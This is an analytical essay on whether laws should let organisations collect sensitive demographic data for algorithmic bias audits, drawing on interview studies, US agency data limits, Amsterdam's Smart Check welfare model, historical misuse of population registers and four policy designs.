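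California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age during device setup and to tell apps the user's age range, so that apps don't need to collect a birth date or face scan. A developer that receives this information counts as knowing the user's age range, so it can no longer avoid its duties to children by not asking. But the information can be wrong, because a child who sets up a device alone can enter any age.

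## Whether the restrictions should be relaxed

The case for letting organisations collect more sensitive data for bias audits rests on four premises:

1. The restrictions prevent audits that would otherwise happen.
2. Audits reduce discrimination.
3. The discrimination they prevent does more harm than collecting the data would.
4. No less intrusive method would do.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. For example, if companies would not run audits even when the law allowed them, lifting a ban would add risk with no benefit.

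### How many audits the law prevents

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, about getting demographic data for bias tests. Almost all described access to the data as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had data on gender and age, and many used it to look for bias. Few had data on race, except in employment, health care and parts of finance.

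This pattern fits a legal explanation, since ethnic origin is special-category data but gender and age are not. But few interviewees thought the GDPR ruled out such audits entirely, and about 80% of the interviewees worked in the United States. They described legal and privacy teams that preferred to avoid any new sensitive data, managers who wanted bias work to help meet the company's performance targets, and companies that feared bad publicity if they asked customers their race. One financial firm could lawfully run a voluntary survey, but few people answered, and better data might have increased its liability.

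Fear of liability under anti-discrimination law is also a legal barrier. Relaxing the rules on data would not remove it and may strengthen it, because a company that could easily have measured a disparity has a weaker excuse for not knowing about it.

Legal permission alone has often not been enough to ensure that systems are tested for bias. Journalists later found that a model Rotterdam had used to detect welfare fraud was biased against women, among others. The GDPR's ban does not cover sex, but according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city had never tested for such bias. Britain has had an exception for equality monitoring since 2018, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* notes that government policy work in 2023 still named missing demographic data as a major barrier to finding bias.

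The law explains more of the gap in the American government. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets federal agencies collect only the information they need for their work and restricts sharing between them. In *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied ten agencies that handle many claims and found that legal barriers prevented four of them from collecting demographic data for some or all programmes. Treasury officials, for example, said that confidentiality laws stopped the IRS from obtaining such data from the Census Bureau.

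Other agencies had the authority but poor data. The housing department recorded the race of people who received disaster grants but not of those it refused, so nobody could compare refusal rates by race. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture banned staff from judging people's race by appearance. In 2019 its software still required an entry for race, and staff supplied more than two-thirds of the race records in a $25 billion aid programme for farmers.

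In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served different groups fairly. Of the 25 agency plans that Gupta and colleagues examined, 21 mentioned missing demographic data, but 13 offered at most a partial or vague remedy. An earlier government survey also suggests that law is only part of the problem. Of its 79 respondents, 47 said statutes against sharing data were a barrier to linking records, but only 19% considered legal limits the greatest barrier to using data to evaluate policy.

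In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) judge cost and organisational risk to be the most likely barriers. The restrictions therefore matter most to organisations that already want to audit. None of these studies estimates how many more audits would take place if the law changed.

### What the audit changed in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications so that staff could investigate those most likely to contain serious errors. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left gender, nationality, age and postcode out of the model, but it still had the data to compare results by sex, age and nationality, and was willing to do so. Because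 this required no special-category data, the project reveals little about lifting the ban, but it is a better test of what happens once someone has measured the bias.

The city wanted the same share of each group to face an unjustified investigation. Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the project with two other news organisations, calculated several measures for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
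|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, which was the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. But its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that the staff who labelled the cases judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones to need investigation. When groups differ like this, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot treat them equally on every measure. If it wrongly flags the same share of all applicants in both groups, it must wrongly flag a larger fraction of the blameless applicants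 in the group that has fewer of them.

The city then changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Among people whose applications had contained a real problem, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among people whose applications had been sound, it did the reverse. This almost equalised how often the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants, but it also widened a gap for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

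In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold for flagging people too low, which it could have corrected, but that the reversal in bias was harder to explain.

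Some of the new gap may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them all. A 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men, and an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a model with such bias.

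After the audit, Amsterdam dropped the biased system and went back to relying on caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, but according to the AI consultant Jiahao Chen, nobody had tried to correct this systematically. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

### When nobody has to act on the results

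The Amsterdam audit had consequences because city officials were prepared to cancel the model. They had also said in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register that the pilot would determine whether the new method was better for residents. Some American banks give their auditors similar power. Andrus and colleagues describe compliance teams that use estimates of race to test finished models and send back any they find discriminatory. But the engineers never see the data, and may not learn what caused the problem.

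The remedy may also lie outside the model. At one health-care organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the cause was a lack of Spanish-language information about sepsis. They could fix that, but they would have missed it if they had deleted the data on language.

Some interviewees had to shelve findings about groups that their company's policies did not cover. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish their audit results but not to close any gap the results show. Publication still gives rejected applicants evidence for a legal claim and lets journalists ask about the results. Without publication or a duty to act, an audit helps only if the company chooses to act on it.

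Collecting the data can also do harm. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that companies that control both the data and the definition of fairness can adjust a system until it looks fair, without improving it for the people affected. Amsterdam's figures, for example, would have let an official describe the first model as biased against Dutch people by reporting only how often flagged applicants turned out to be blameless.

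An audit also assumes that the organisation should be using the system. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who called for an end to the project in 2022. They argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that would have applied even if error rates had been equal across groups.

### What collecting the data can lead to

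The strongest argument for the restrictions is that governments have used population data to persecute people. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipal registers recorded residents' religion. The German occupiers used the registers, along with the compulsory registration of Jews in 1941, to find Jews to deport. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, a far higher share than in Belgium or France, though historians give several reasons for the difference.

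In 1942, the US Census Bureau gave the army tables showing how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in each small area. The tables contained no names, but they helped the army round up Japanese Americans for internment, so removing names does not always protect a group. In 1943, after Congress had suspended the census confidentiality rules, the bureau also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C.

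Governments still reuse personal data in ways that people did not expect when they provided it. In June 2025 the US health department chose to give immigration authorities data it had collected on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The data included immigration status, and enrollees had supplied it to get medical care. Twenty states sued, and in August a federal judge temporarily barred immigration officers from using those states' data for deportations. In December the judge allowed the officers to use basic details such as addresses.

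Andrus and Villeneuve add risks that arise even without such reuse, including misclassification. A woman may describe herself as mixed-race while most employers see her as black, so an audit based on her own answer could miss discrimination based on how she looks. Broad categories can hide small groups, and fixed categories poorly fit people whose identity changes over time.

Another risk is surveillance. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that governments and companies already watch disadvantaged communities closely, often in the name of improving services. People who fear exposure may change their behaviour. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it on the app. Data from some people can also expose others who never agreed to share theirs. Andrus and Villeneuve cite the US immigration agency's purchase of phone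 location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

In *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list five arguments against a new exception for bias audits:

- People may dislike an organisation storing sensitive facts about them even if nobody looks at them, and European courts treat storage itself as an interference with privacy.
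- The data may leak, or the organisation or the police may use them for something else.
- Organisations may use the exception as an excuse to collect large amounts of data about vulnerable groups.
- People may trust an organisation more if it does not collect such data.
- The techniques for building fair AI are immature, so collecting the data may not lead to a fair system.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius give two arguments for relaxing the restrictions: organisations could test their systems and then correct or abandon biased ones, and people might trust an organisation more if they knew it ran such tests. They find the trust argument weak, along with the opposing argument that such tests could reduce trust. The two largely cancel out, since the same audit could reassure one customer and alarm another. Smart Check supports the argument that the techniques are still immature, though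 van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius expect that argument to weaken as methods improve.

Defenders of audits can reply that the worst historical cases involved permanent records of whole populations, whereas an audit may need only a temporary sample. Suppose a lender has a 1% chance each year of losing control of its audit data. If it keeps the ethnic origin of 1,000 applicants for five years, it will expose about 50 people on average. If it keeps data on 300 applicants for six months, it will expose an average of 1.5. The lender in the earlier example needed to approve 16 more people from group B to reach the four-fifths threshold, so an audit could easily help more people than it would expose on average.

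That comparison has limits. A leak exposes everyone in the sample at once, and being refused a car loan is usually less serious than a hostile family or government learning that someone is gay. A legal promise about how data will be used also protects people less than deletion does, because a later government can change the law and use any records that were kept.

Missing data can also hurt the same communities. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many American states and local authorities failed to record patients' race, although the federal health agency had asked them to. Andrus and Villeneuve note that this hid how vulnerable black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Misclassification is a better reason to let people describe themselves and correct mistakes than to collect nothing.

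The added danger also depends on what records already exist. An American lender that surveys its applicants' race reveals little about where black Americans live, because anyone can look that up in the census. Few countries have a list of people by sexual orientation, so an audit that creates even part of one adds a new danger.

### Where the substitutes fall short

Many audits can use invented applications, estimates or a statistics office's records instead of new sensitive data. Less formal methods also help. Some practitioners interviewed by Andrus and colleagues used written complaints to find out which groups a product served badly. One consultant worked with a client's staff to map possible routes to discrimination, without seeing any of its data. An auditor can use these less formal methods to decide where to look, but not to measure how large a gap between groups is.

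The substitutes work worst for sexual orientation, disability and religion. Names reveal little about the first two, official records are often missing or incomplete, and the groups may be too small for a voluntary survey. Anti-discrimination law can then become hard to enforce. A manager at a financial firm told Andrus and colleagues that American regulators do not enforce the rules against discrimination by sexual orientation, because they know the data are hard to get.

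It is also hard to use the substitutes to explain a gap, because someone has to link each person's background to the rest of their application. Having a trusted third party do the linking is less intrusive, but it still requires the sensitive data.

Less intrusive methods would therefore suffice for more audits than supporters of relaxing the restrictions often suggest. They are least likely to suffice when an audit concerns traits that names and records do not reveal, or when an organisation has already found a gap and needs to know its cause.

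### Four policy designs

Legislatures have four main options, which they can combine.

| Design | Who holds the new data | Audits it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow exception | The organisation, for a limited time | Those that willing organisations avoid for legal reasons | Unwilling organisations can ignore it |
| Duty to audit | The organisation or its auditor | Those that organisations avoid because of cost or fear | It may become a formality |
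| Access only for regulators or statistics offices | A public body | Those that the body has the records and staff to run | It puts more data in the hands of the state |
| No change | Nobody | None | Gaps stay hidden where the substitutes fail |

A narrow exception suits organisations such as a lender whose staff want to test a model but whose lawyers object. The EU has one in Article 4a of the AI Act. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, at least six non-EU countries and territories besides Britain, including Ghana, Jersey and South Africa, have exceptions that allow sensitive data to be used to combat discrimination. An exception works poorly if lawyers cannot tell what it covers. Before Article 4a existed, the European Parliament's *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (2025) suggested that legislative reform or further guidance might be needed to clarify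 how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. Guidance is cheaper than legislation and exposes nobody's data, so regulators should try it first if existing law already permits the audit.

**A duty to audit** would compel companies that are reluctant to audit, which an exception would not do. American mortgage lenders, for example, record applicants' race because the law requires it. But companies under such a duty would still need a lawful way to get the data. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but that hiring companies generally cannot rely on applicants' consent to process sensitive data. Without an exception, they could be unable to look for some of the most important biases.

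The duty should also require an organisation that finds a large gap in the test to investigate it, consider alternatives and publish its reasons for keeping the system. This would be safer than requiring every gap to disappear, which would tempt companies to break American law by setting different pass marks for different groups. The duty should also cover the process that the system replaces. Otherwise an organisation could return to biased human decisions, as Amsterdam did, without having to correct them. The duty also needs a basis in statute. President Trump revoked Biden's order on equity assessments on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the agencies' duty to carry them out.

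**Access only for public bodies** keeps sensitive data away from lenders and employers. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Statistics Netherlands or researchers approved by a regulator could hold the data, but say that the cost and practicality need more study. Gupta and colleagues propose that Congress let US federal agencies link their records to assess bias. Only an office separate from the officials who decide claims could see the results for individuals. For instance, the Treasury's tax analysts could use census data on race, but the staff who choose whom to audit could not.

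This design works best for traits already in public records, since the state then learns little new. It offers the least protection against the state itself. In the Medicaid case, one part of a government shared data with another, and an internal barrier would not stop a government that decided to remove it. For religion or sexual orientation, a temporary sample held by a university or another independent body would be safer than a new government register. Andrus and Villeneuve favour giving the people in the data more control, for example through a cooperative whose members decide which audits may use their information. But companies have little reason to work with such bodies unless the law requires it, and people who need money may be the most willing to sell their data.

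**No change** is a reasonable choice where the substitutes work, or where a government might turn the data against the people in them. But a lender can then go on refusing good applicants from a small group for years without anyone noticing. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* that weighing these risks should be a political decision. Researchers can estimate how many people an audit would help and how many a leak would expose, but they cannot determine how much risk a minority should accept for fairer decisions. Members of the groups concerned should have a large say in that decision, since they would gain most from the audits and suffer most from misuse of the data.
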